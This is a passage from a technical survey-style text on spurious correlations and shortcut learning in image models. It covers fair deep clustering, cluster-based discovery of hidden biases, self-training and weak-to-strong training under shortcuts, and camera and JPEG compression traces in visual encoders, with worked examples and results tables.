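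For most other cues, someone has to record the value for every image. Research on fair clustering makes this assumption, since its usual aim is to keep attributes such as gender from deciding the clusters. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Fair Clustering via Maximizing and Minimizing Mutual Information*, proposed a method called FCMI. If X stands for the images, C for their clusters and G for the recorded cue, FCMI aims to maximise

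I(X; C | G) − γ I(G; C)

The first term is the information that clusters carry about the images beyond the cue. The second is the information they carry about the cue, and γ sets how heavily it counts. The expression can be rewritten as

H(C) − H(C | X) − (1 + γ) I(G; C)

where H measures uncertainty. The first two terms favour equal clusters and confident assignments, as SeLa does, so only the last term is new.

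FCMI also trains an autoencoder that has a separate decoder for rebuilding images with each value of the cue. For example, if one decoder handles only images with inverted colours, the encoder does not need to record the inversion.

*Deep Fair Discriminative Clustering* (Zhang and Davidson, 2021) makes the clusters independent of the cue more directly. Its method, DFDC, takes the network's current cluster probabilities and finds the closest assignment in which every cluster has the same mix of cue values as the whole dataset. The network then trains on this assignment as pseudo-labels, and the cycle repeats. DFDC also keeps an ordinary clustering loss, because training on the fair assignment alone would damage the clusters.

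A common test uses handwritten digits in two colour schemes, one the reverse of the other. Accuracy is the share of correct images after each cluster has been paired with a digit. Balance is the number of images in a cluster's rarer colour scheme divided by the number in its more common one, taken from the worst cluster. The table gives results from Zeng and colleagues' comparison:

| Method | Accuracy | Balance |
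|---|---|---|
| K-means on an autoencoder's representations | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| DEC, ordinary deep clustering | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| ScFC, fair clustering without a deep network | 51.3% | 100.0% |
| DFC, deep fair clustering | 49.9% | 80.0% |
| DFDC, deep fair clustering | 58.9% | 94.6% |
| FCMI, deep fair clustering | 88.4% | 99.5% |

A balance of zero means that at least one cluster contains almost only images in one colour scheme. If all ten clusters did, accuracy could not exceed 50%, because the cluster paired with a digit would contain none of that digit's images in the other scheme. The accuracy of both ordinary methods is below this limit. Here, removing the cue also makes the clusters more accurate.

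The independence term may not account for most of FCMI's improvement over k-means. On a mixture of two digit collections, where the cue is the collection an image came from, FCMI reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for k-means on an autoencoder. Without the independence term, FCMI still reached 95.2%, and balance fell only from 10.7% to 8.2%. The separate decoders probably remove much of the cue on their own. On photographs of office objects from several sources, the improvement was smaller, from 63.8% with k-means to 70.0% with FCMI.

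### The cost of forced independence

The reversed digits are an easy test because each digit is equally common in both colour schemes, so clusters that match the digits perfectly are also independent of colour. When digit and colour are spuriously correlated, clusters cannot both match the digits perfectly and be independent of colour.

Suppose that a collection has 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, and that the background matches the bird in 95% of images. Two equal clusters that are independent of the background must each contain 50 images with water and 50 with land. The best they can do is this:

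| | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Cluster 1 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Cluster 2 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |

Cluster 1 has 55 waterbirds and cluster 2 has 55 landbirds, so the clusters match the bird type in 110 of 200 images, or 55%. Clusters that followed the background would match the bird type in 95%. If the background matches the bird type in a share r of images, where r is at least one half, the limit on the clusters' match is 1.5 − r. For example, if the background matched in only 80% of images, the clusters could match in at most 70%. Using more clusters does not raise the limit, even if each is assigned the bird type it fits better.

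The constraint rules out the correct grouping because the type of bird is correlated with the background. A linear probe on the encoder could still do better than 55%, but pseudo-labels like these would provide little training signal about birds.

The conflict is avoided if the clusters only have to be independent of the background within each class, waterbirds and landbirds. Clusters that match the two classes exactly meet this weaker requirement, but checking it takes the class labels that self-supervised learning is meant to do without.

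### Clustering a biased network

Researchers can also use class labels to look for a cue that nobody has identified. They train a network in the ordinary way, cluster its representations, and use the clusters as labels for the unknown cue when training a second network. The first network learns the bias from human labels, so these methods do not show how to remove an unknown cue without class labels.

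*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that clusters the images of each class separately, so the clusters can only reflect differences within a class. Sohoni and colleagues argue that these differences should be visible, because a network that misclassifies one kind of waterbird more often than another must represent the two kinds differently. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when images are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It then trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

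Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, also cluster within each class, but they use plain k-means with eight clusters and replace group DRO with fixed rules for weighting. Each image in cluster k gets the weight

average loss of cluster k / number of images in cluster k

If one cluster has 100 images with an average loss of 0.5 and another has 10,000 images with an average loss of 0.1, each image in the small cluster gets 500 times the weight of an image in the large one. The total weight of a cluster depends only on its average loss, not on its number of images.

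Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, cluster all classes together. They find the clusters in a validation set without the spurious correlation, then assign each training image to the nearest cluster. While the second network trains, a penalty on each image changes how its representation relates to others:

α × (average similarity to images in the same cluster) − β × (average similarity to images of the same class in other clusters)

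Minimising this loss pushes apart images that share the suspected cue and pulls together images that share only the class. α and β control the strength of the two effects. Choosing them also requires the unbiased validation set, which is hard to build without knowing the bias.

The table compares these methods with training on the true bias labels. In the coloured-digit data, each digit has its own background colour in 99.9% or 99% of training images, while the test colours are random. Unbiased accuracy for CelebA gives equal weight to every combination of label and cue.

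| Method and data | Measure | Ordinary training | Clusters as bias labels | True bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.3% | 76.2% | – |
| GEORGE, CelebA | Worst group | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Seo and colleagues, Waterbirds | Worst group | 62.4% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| Seo and colleagues, CelebA | Worst group | 41.0% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Barbano and colleagues, CelebA | Unbiased | 70.3% | 84.0% | 91.2% |
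| Barbano and colleagues, digits, 99.9% | Unbiased | 10.4% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Barbano and colleagues, digits, 99% | Unbiased | 89.1% | 88.1% | 96.0% |

Clusters usually helped, but true labels helped more in most cases. In their comparison, Seo and colleagues also changed the training method, using group DRO with the true labels and their own weighting with the clusters.

The way they weight clusters probably explains part of their advantage over GEORGE on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 57.4% when they weighted clusters by loss alone, which is closer to group DRO, 76.6% when they used size alone, and 82.5% when they used both.

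Another advantage of clusters is that they are not tied to one named cue. Seo and colleagues ran eight tests of blond hair recognition, one with groups defined by gender alone and seven with groups defined by gender and a second attribute, such as age or heavy makeup. Their method averaged 90.8% unbiased accuracy across the tests with a single model. Group DRO averaged 87.8%, although it trained a separate model on the true groups for each test.

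### When the clusters miss the bias

GEORGE groups most of the exceptions to a shortcut into one cluster but mixes them with many other images. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, and these made up at least 19% of the cluster. A cluster at both minimums would contain roughly 270 images, including about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the minimums for blond men were 88% and 14%.

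On both datasets, GEORGE reduced each representation to a single number, the image's position relative to the first network's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering this number amounts to picking out the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. Used this way, GEORGE is similar to Just Train Twice, and blurred or mislabelled images can cause the same errors in both.

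Sohoni and colleagues solved the problem on CelebA by clustering the output of BiT, a network trained on a very large image collection, instead of the biased network's output. At least 93% of the images in one cluster showed blond men, and that cluster contained at least 68% of all images of blond men. Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, two points below the accuracy achieved by training with the true labels.

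On the other datasets, BiT gave worse results than the biased network's own representations. The silhouette score could not have guided the choice between the two, because it was lower for BiT on every dataset, even CelebA. Choosing correctly would have required at least a few images with group labels.

Clusters can also miss a bias because it is weak. With the coloured digits, the 99% case is easier for ordinary training, but retraining on the clusters slightly lowered accuracy. The first network had learned to recognise the digits, so its clusters followed the digits more than the colours. The penalty then pushed apart images of the same digit.

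Barbano and colleagues got better clusters by taking them after 10 passes through the data instead of 80, because networks tend to learn the colour first. When the colour matched in 99% of images, accuracy with the early clusters was 93.5%. When it matched in 99.5%, accuracy rose from 74.4% with late clusters to 92.9% with early ones, close to the 93.9% achieved with true labels. On CelebA, early clusters made almost no difference for hair colour, and for heavy makeup they lowered unbiased accuracy from 72.2% to 67.6%.

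How strong a cue has to be follows from a simple model in Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*. Suppose that the core feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and that the background is +B for water and −B for land. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images, the average waterbird is at (0.9B, 1) and the average landbird at (−0.9B, −1). A waterbird on land, at (−B, 1), is closer to the average landbird if

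0.9B² > 1

which requires B to be above about 1.05. If the background matches in only 60% of images, the condition becomes 0.2B² > 1, and B must be above 2.24. For weaker cues, the exceptions remain closest to their own class and this test does not find them. When the cue matches the label in every image, there are no exceptions to find.

Their method, NSF, uses the test to split each class into typical images and exceptions. It then averages the centres of the two subsets with equal weight. For waterbirds, the centres (B, 1) and (−B, 1) average to (0, 1), so the background cancels out. NSF then rescales the representation to bring all images of a class near this point, and refits the last layer. The researchers report an average improvement of about 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training across four image and text benchmarks and a medical dataset.

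*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the idea behind the BiT experiment. Its method, CHORD, looks for exceptions in several representations of the same images, including some from self-supervised encoders. These encoders did not learn from the biased labels, so they may separate cues that the biased network mixes together.

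An encoder may separate the images by something irrelevant, such as pose, so CHORD tests each proposed split in the biased network's own representation. It shrinks the differences between the two halves of the split and checks whether images that were closer to another class are now closer to their own. CHORD gives extra weight only to these images when it refits the last layer.

CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy on the four standard benchmarks among the compared methods that use no bias labels. It leaves the biased network's encoder unchanged, so it depends on that encoder having learned the core features.

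### Finding a bias without removing it

Clusters can reveal a problem in a model even when retraining does not help. Sohoni and colleagues trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Many of the benign lesions were photographed beside a brightly coloured patch, which made those images very easy to classify.

The network gave a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one with probability 0.957 overall, but 0.922 when the benign images included only those without a patch. GEORGE put images with and without patches into different clusters more than 99% of the time.

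In 70% of runs, the clustering also separated out a group the researchers had not been looking for. At least 77% of the images in this cluster showed lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with less than 7% in each of the other clusters. Performance on the benign lesions that needed a biopsy was only 0.875, so a hospital relying on the overall figure would overestimate how well the network performs on them.

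Neither retraining with GEORGE nor group DRO with the true patch labels improved these results. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that the images without patches are simply harder to classify. In that case, giving them more weight cannot make up for the missing information.

Clusters can also give a rough estimate of worst-group accuracy when nobody has labelled the groups. On Waterbirds, a model trained in the ordinary way had 97.3% accuracy on average, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 95.7%, 56.7% and 40.3%. In both cases the clusters revealed a serious failure but understated it, as one would expect when they mix exceptions with easier images.

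Clusters also have no descriptive names. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, criticises GEORGE for identifying its groups only by number. With GEORGE, someone has to look through the images in a cluster to work out what they have in common. UNMASK instead describes each group with a logical rule that people can read.

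## Self-training: when a model's own predictions weaken a shortcut

In self-training, a classifier first learns from images labelled by humans, then predicts labels for unlabelled images and trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. Most versions keep only the most confident predictions and repeat the cycle several times. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that, under some conditions, this process weakens a shortcut. One would expect it to strengthen the shortcut, because a classifier that relies on the background produces pseudo-labels that follow the background.

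They analysed a closely related method, which minimises the entropy of the predictions on new images. *Tent* (2020), which presents a method for adapting a network while it is in use, defines entropy as

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, H is 0.69 when both have a probability of 50%, and 0.33 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Minimising entropy makes a classifier more confident and requires no labels. For the simplified loss that Chen, Wei and colleagues use, it is equivalent to self-training in which the classifier relabels the images after every small training step.

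### Clear and unclear birds

Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of contributions from the bird and the background. The bird contributes 2 towards the right answer in clear pictures and 0.5 in unclear ones. The background contributes 1, towards the right answer in half of the new images and towards the wrong answer in the other half. The simplified loss is e^(−|score|), which falls as the score moves away from zero in either direction. A clear bird scores 3 or 1, depending on the background, so its average loss is (e⁻³ + e⁻¹)/2 = 0.21.

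The table shows what happens to the average loss as the classifier relies less on the background, with the bird's contribution held fixed:

| New images | Background contributes 1 | Background contributes 0.5 | Background contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear birds | 0.209 | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| Unclear birds | 0.415 | 0.684 | 0.607 |
| 95% clear, 5% unclear | 0.219 | 0.179 | 0.159 |
| 80% clear, 20% unclear | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.230 |

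For clear birds, a misleading background lowers the classifier's confidence more than a helpful one raises it, so reducing the background's influence lowers the loss. For unclear birds, the background determines the prediction, so reducing its influence makes the classifier less confident and raises the loss. The same weights apply to all images, so the result depends on the share of clear birds. If 95% are clear, the loss keeps falling until the classifier ignores the background, which also corrects its mistakes on unclear birds. If only 80% are clear, the loss must rise before it can fall, so gradient descent gets stuck while the classifier still uses the background.

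The proof covers linear classifiers, and its assumptions rule out this second case. In the new images, the cue must follow a bell curve and be unrelated to the label and the core features. The core features must form well-separated clusters that are neither too broad nor too narrow. The first classifier must be fairly accurate on the new images and must not rely too heavily on the cue. Training then reduces the weight on the cue below any small ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The theorem does not strictly apply to Waterbirds, because a background that is either land or water does not follow a bell curve, but the example shows that the mechanism can still work.

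### Faces and coloured digits

Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested neural networks. On CelebA they reversed the usual task, so that the network had to predict gender and hair colour was the spurious cue. On handwritten digits the cue was colour, which was unrelated to the digit in the new images. The table shows accuracy on new images:

| Task | How often the cue followed the label in the labelled data | Before self-training | After |
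|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of faces | always | 81% | 88% |
| Digits in two classes | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| Digits in ten classes | 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Digits in ten classes | 97% | 72% | 67% |

The last two rows show that the result of self-training depends heavily on the first classifier. A slightly stronger correlation in the labelled data made that classifier 10 points less accurate on new images, and self-training then made it even less accurate.

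The test on faces was easier than the theorem requires. All the labelled faces were blond men or women with other hair colours, while the 57,000 unlabelled faces had CelebA's natural mix. By the group counts given earlier for CelebA's training set, a rule that calls blond people men and everyone else women would be right for only about 45% of faces. The unlabelled faces therefore tended to contradict the hair-colour cue, whereas the theorem only requires the cue to be unrelated to the label.

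Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, started from a worse classifier. In their labelled photographs of faces, every woman was blond and no man was, while in the unlabelled ones hair colour was unrelated to gender. Self-training raised accuracy only from 67.1% to 71.6%, and a new network trained on the resulting pseudo-labels recognised only 47.1% of the non-blond women as women. On photographs of objects with a different tint for each class, self-training raised accuracy from 14.0% to 17.6%.

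They also tried unlabelled faces in which hair colour matched gender perfectly. The classifier labelled nearly all of these correctly, so self-training only added more examples of the same kind. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, but a new network trained on the pseudo-labels reached only 69.1%. The correlation did not make the classifier noticeably worse, but the set contained no images in which hair colour conflicted with gender, which could have weakened its reliance on hair colour.

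A second model with different weaknesses can help. Jain and colleagues paired a network limited to small image patches with one given only outlines, which carry little colour. Each trained on the other's confident pseudo-labels as well as its own. A new network trained on their combined labels reached 92.0% when hair and gender were unrelated in the unlabelled faces, but only 78.5% when they matched perfectly, below the 80.9% that the outline network reached using the labelled faces alone.

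A shortcut can make a classifier confident, so choosing confident predictions does not solve the problem. In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), the quarter of predictions that a network was most confident in on the worst group of Waterbirds was also the least accurate. Minimising entropy on the test images lowered worst-group accuracy. The paper's remedy scrambles the object in each image and measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops. The network then trains mainly on images where the drop is large, since those predictions depended on the object's shape. This raised worst-group accuracy above its starting point.

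### What a labelled start adds

In the bird example, suppose the bird (the core feature) and the background (the cue) each take two values and are unrelated. Swapping their contributions to the score then leaves the loss unchanged, and minimising the loss strengthens whichever contributes more at the start. In self-training, the human labels can make the bird contribute more at the start. Clustering-based self-labelling starts without labels, so which feature contributes more depends on the first representation, the augmentations and the cluster sizes. The condition that the first classifier be accurate has no equivalent in clustering, because the clusters do not stand for particular classes.

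The two approaches can also work together. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, first trained an encoder without labels on both the labelled and the new images. They call this step contrastive learning, but they used the clustering method SwAV. They then trained a classifier on the labelled images and continued with self-training on the new ones. The table shows average accuracy on new images over eight benchmarks, in which the new images differ from the labelled ones in kind or origin:

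| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 48.9% |
| Labels, then self-training | 57.0% |
| SwAV, then labels | 62.4% |
| SwAV, then labels and self-training | 67.6% |

When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same source, adding self-training to SwAV raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%.

Garg and colleagues explain the gain from combining contrastive learning with self-training using a simplified model that has one core and one spurious feature. Self-training after ordinary training succeeds if the core feature separates the classes by at least as much as the spurious feature varies in the new images. If the separation is much smaller, self-training increases reliance on the spurious feature and accuracy ends near 50%. Contrastive learning makes the core feature more prominent without removing the spurious one, which can make the initial classifier good enough for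 self-training to remove the remaining reliance on the spurious feature.

Probe results from the real encoders are consistent with this account. Probes fitted to labelled images from the new source scored about 14 points higher on encoders pretrained with SwAV than on the others. Self-training hardly changed these scores, but it improved probes fitted to the original labelled images. So SwAV improved the representation, while self-training mostly improved how the classifier used it.

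In the model, however, augmentations disturb all features equally. If real augmentations preserve the background better than the bird, as seems likely for Waterbirds, pretraining might strengthen the wrong feature. The eight benchmarks also have no planted cue, so the gains in accuracy are not evidence that a shortcut became weaker.

### A strong model learning from a weak one

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model, the teacher, labels images for a stronger one, the student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked when the student outperforms its teacher if both sets of images contain a spurious correlation. Let ℓ be the share of minority examples, such as waterbirds on land, in the teacher's labelled data, u the share in the unlabelled data, and t the share in the test data. If the two models represent the groups in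 unrelated ways, the errors due to the spurious correlation are

teacher: c(t − ℓ)², student: c(u − ℓ)²

where c grows with the difference between the groups. The teacher is most reliable on the mix of groups it learned from, and the student copies its average behaviour on the unlabelled mix.

If 5% of both sets are minority examples, the student's error from this source is zero. When the shares are equal and there are enough pseudo-labels, the student is guaranteed to beat the teacher. If ℓ is 0.05 but u and t are 0.5, both errors are 0.20c, so the student keeps all of the teacher's bias. If ℓ is 0.4, u is 0.1 and t is 0.5, this error is nine times as large for the student as for the teacher. The student may still do better overall unless c is large, because random errors in the original labels harm it less than they harm the teacher.

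The formulas come from a linear regression model, but experiments on Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 and two other datasets gave similar results. The researchers trained only the final layers on top of five fixed pretrained encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP. When the teacher had learned from the original biased data and the unlabelled images were equally biased, students outperformed their teachers on average. This advantage shrank as the unlabelled images became more balanced. With an unbiased teacher, more minority examples helped.

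This seems to contradict the advice to self-train on data without the correlation. The results probably differ because the teacher labels every image only once, whereas the classifier in Chen, Wei and colleagues' analysis revises its labels as it improves. The experiments also measure the student's gain over its teacher, which can be small even when the student is accurate.

Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the images it classifies with the most confidence. They use the loss (1 − p^q)/q to limit the influence of pseudo-labels to which the student assigns low probability. Learning from Failure uses the same kind of loss to strengthen a bias. Worst-group accuracy rose by a relative 21.1% on Waterbirds, and by 3.8% and 7.7% on two other datasets. When the teacher is biased and the unlabelled images are balanced, the selection tends to drop minority examples, which brings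 the mix of images closer to that of the teacher's training data. Most debiasing methods instead give minority examples more weight.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that a student model trained to copy a teacher that was only partly debiased may amplify the remaining bias.

### Lopsided pseudo-labels

Errors can build up even without a planted cue. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes how training on wrong predictions makes a network more confident in them and harder to correct. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022), Wang, Wu and colleagues found that these errors tend to favour certain classes. They studied FixMatch, which uses confident predictions on lightly altered images as labels for heavily altered versions. On CIFAR-10, its pseudo-labels were unevenly distributed, although the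 labelled and unlabelled images were evenly divided among the ten classes. It often labelled ships as planes. They also found that CLIP assigned more than 3,500 ImageNet photographs to one category, about three times the true number.

Their correction keeps a running average p̂ of the predicted probability for each class and subtracts λ log p̂ from the class's score before choosing a pseudo-label. Suppose the average is 20% for planes and 5% for ships, and a picture scores 2.0 as a plane and 1.5 as a ship. With λ = 0.5, the scores become 2.8 and 3.0, so the pseudo-label changes from plane to ship. With λ = 1, the correction would amount to dividing each probability by its average, which is the rule Kittler and colleagues derived for equal clusters. A second adjustment, in the training loss, makes the network learn higher scores for classes it rarely predicts.

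With four labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, the first adjustment raised accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%, and using both adjustments raised it to 94.6%. CLIP classified 59.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly without further training. Ordinary self-training on its predictions lowered this to 55.7%, whereas the corrected version raised it to 68.3%.

The correction balances classes, not groups. If half the new photographs show water and a classifier labels them all by background, its average prediction for each kind of bird is already 50%, so the correction changes nothing.

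Balancing is more useful when the bias itself favours one class. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) started with a classifier that recognised 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women in a collection of mostly East Asian faces. Ordinary self-training on a racially balanced collection gave 97.4% and 54.1%. Self-training with equal numbers of confident "male" and "female" pseudo-labels gave 82.4% and 77.3%.

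However, equal numbers can be wrong for the new images. When those images showed only East Asian women, balancing lowered overall test accuracy from 81.3% to 71.6%. But with FlexMatch, a variant that adjusts the confidence threshold for each class, balancing raised accuracy on the same data from 56.0% to 71.9%.

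## Camera and compression traces: a shortcut people cannot see

People can see a background or a hair colour once they know to look for it, but cameras and software also leave marks that are almost invisible, like the coloured lens fringes that revealed a patch's position in Doersch and colleagues' puzzle. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting controls how much. The setting has nothing to do with what the picture shows, but it can still correlate with a label if, for example, photographs of one species come mostly from a website that compresses them all in the same way.

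Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 frozen encoders. Twenty-four had learned from captions (versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), 11 from human labels, and 12 by self-supervision. Nine of the 12 self-supervised encoders were versions of DINO and DINOv2, which sort images into unnamed categories of their own, so the results are also relevant to self-labelling.

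### Reading the traces from a representation

To study processing traces, Ramos and colleagues altered ImageNet and iNaturalist images in known ways and fitted linear probes to identify the alteration. They used six JPEG settings, three levels of sharpening, three sizes (halved, unchanged or doubled) and four methods of resizing. On ImageNet, probes on the best caption-trained encoders identified the JPEG setting with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They also exceeded 80% for sharpening and size, where guessing gives 33%. Probes also did well on many label-trained encoders, mostly ConvNeXts, a modern type of convolutional network. Accuracy was generally lowest on the self-supervised encoders for all four alterations.

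Camera traces are harder to isolate because people use different cameras for different subjects. A probe might predict a long lens because the photograph shows a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera records and split them so that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. They also covered the central 95% of every image, leaving a thin border with too little content to recognise objects.

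Probes could still identify the camera's maker from this border more accurately than the 11% expected from guessing among nine makers. Accuracy was above 20% for every caption-trained encoder and above 30% for some. Some label-trained encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder passed 30%. The three families differed less here than for compression, and a self-supervised encoder had the highest score on some camera settings.

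The first published version of the paper showed a larger gap between encoder families. Ramos and colleagues reported that a probe could tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time with most caption-trained encoders, but was much less accurate with self-supervised ones. They later resized and cropped images the same way for all encoders before the masking, so some of the original gap probably came from how much of the border each encoder received.

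They also looked at whole photographs and counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not:

| Encoder | Trained on | Neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | captions | 59.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | labels | 57.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | labels | 53.1% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | images alone | 58.3% |
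| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | images alone | 54.1% |

CLIP stands out, but the self-supervised encoders in the table do no better than the label-trained ones. No part of the images was masked, so these figures also reflect differences in subject.

### When traces agree or conflict with the label

A trace in the representation matters more if it changes which object a classifier recognises. Ramos and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the training images with the most similar representations. In one condition, training images of the correct category had the same JPEG setting as the test image and all others had a different one, so the trace helped the classifier. In another, they reversed the settings, so the trace made errors more likely.

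In one example with a caption-trained ConvNeXt, four of the ten nearest neighbours were from the right category when all images had the same compression. This rose to eight when compression differences favoured the right category and fell to two when they favoured the wrong ones. Across the encoders, JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the resizing method had little effect. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to these traces, and self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive.

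Ordinary robustness tests miss this problem because they give all the training images one setting and all the test images another, which lowered accuracy only slightly here. The harm comes from how the settings are distributed over the categories. Suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.60 to others of its category and 0.50 to the rest, and that sharing a JPEG setting adds 0.15. If no training image shares the test image's setting, the right category still has the higher similarity, 0.60 to 0.50. If only images in the wrong categories share it, those categories have the higher similarity, 0.65 to 0.60.

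The conflicting condition is extreme because it requires a different training set for every test image. A second test was closer to real use. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photo from each pair to search for the other. Some encoders found the matching photo almost every time when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the match. When the rest came from the same type of camera as the search photo, the success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85%. All the encoders did worse in this condition, and the caption-trained ones declined the most.

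### Compression and category in ImageNet

A 2026 follow-up to this work proposes that encoders learn the traces as shortcuts, because compression and camera type correlate with the labels or captions used in training. The researchers measured the link in ImageNet with Cramér's V, which compares two sets of categories:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1)))

Cramér's V measures how strongly object category and JPEG setting are linked, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect link. It is calculated from a table that counts the images for every combination of category and setting. The formula is V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1))), where χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if category and setting were unrelated, N is the number of images, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V was 0.047 for the usual version of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, and 0.067 for the larger version,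 with about 21,000.

These links are weak. For comparison, V between bird and background in the Waterbirds training set is 0.87. Chance alone also pushes V above zero when there are many categories. With 1.28 million images and 1,000 categories, chance would produce a V of about √(999/1,280,000) = 0.028, and about 0.04 for the larger version. If the researchers did not correct for this, part of each figure is noise, though a link would remain.

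To test the effect of a stronger link between compression and category, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 categories. Each training image received its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 on the human labels. As p rose, the network's representation contained more information about compression, and misleading compression harmed object recognition more. At p = 100%, the representations of two sample categories were almost completely mixed, and the images separated by JPEG setting instead.

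If the settings are spread evenly over the categories, Cramér's V in this experiment equals p. ImageNet's natural link, with a V of 0.047, is therefore about as strong as the link at a p of 5%, far below the 50% to 100% where the researchers describe the clearest effects. The experiment shows that a link with the label can create the shortcut, but not that the natural link is strong enough to explain the traces in existing encoders.

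Networks trained with the planted link also became more sensitive to resizing, which the researchers had not linked to anything. They suggest that such networks learn to use fine pixel-level detail in general. Linking resizing instead of compression to the categories gave similar results, as did replacing the ResNet-50 with vision transformers.

To test learning from captions, the researchers selected three sets of images from Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web pictures. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and chose images so that the link between topic and camera information was weaker than usual in one set, natural in another and stronger in the third. Networks trained like CLIP on the set with the stronger link were more easily misled by camera traces and recognised objects less well. Training on the set with the weaker link had the opposite effect. This test is more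 realistic than planting compression traces, because the researchers only chose among existing photographs.

### Removing the traces

One remedy is to add augmentations that disturb fine detail and colour during training: random colour changes (colour jitter), conversion to greyscale, and blur. DINOv2 uses these as well. The other remedy leaves the trained encoder unchanged and puts a linear layer on top of it. Training alternates between two steps:

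1. A classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
2. The layer learns to make that classifier's predictions uniform over the settings and to push apart images with the same setting, while keeping its output close to the original representation.

The method is called adversarial because the layer and the classifier have opposite aims. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. The first three columns give a probe's accuracy at identifying each trace, and the "effect" columns give the influence of a trace on object recognition, in percentage points:

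| Training | JPEG setting | Size | Camera maker | Effect of JPEG | Effect of size | Effect of camera type | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Added augmentations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |
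| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | – | – | – | – |

The adversarial layer learned only from JPEG settings, yet it also reduced the traces of size and camera maker. Li and colleagues found the opposite on UrbanCars, where removing one shortcut strengthened another. The results may differ because compression, resizing and camera traces all depend on the same fine detail, whereas a background and a cow beside the car are separate cues. Each remedy lowered object accuracy by about one point, and the two together lowered it by 1.7 points.

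The augmentations also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on unusual test images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renderings of objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The researchers attribute these gains to the weaker traces, but training on greyscale images could also help directly, because sketches have little colour. The adversarial layer also improved results on unusual images for many encoders, especially those with the strongest traces, but it sometimes worsened DINOv2's results.

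### Whether labels are the cause

The follow-up argues that self-supervised encoders carry weaker traces because their training has no labels or captions that the traces could help predict. These encoders are less biased by both measurements from the first section, since compression is harder to read from their representations and does less harm to object recognition. However, the encoder families also differ in their augmentations and training data.

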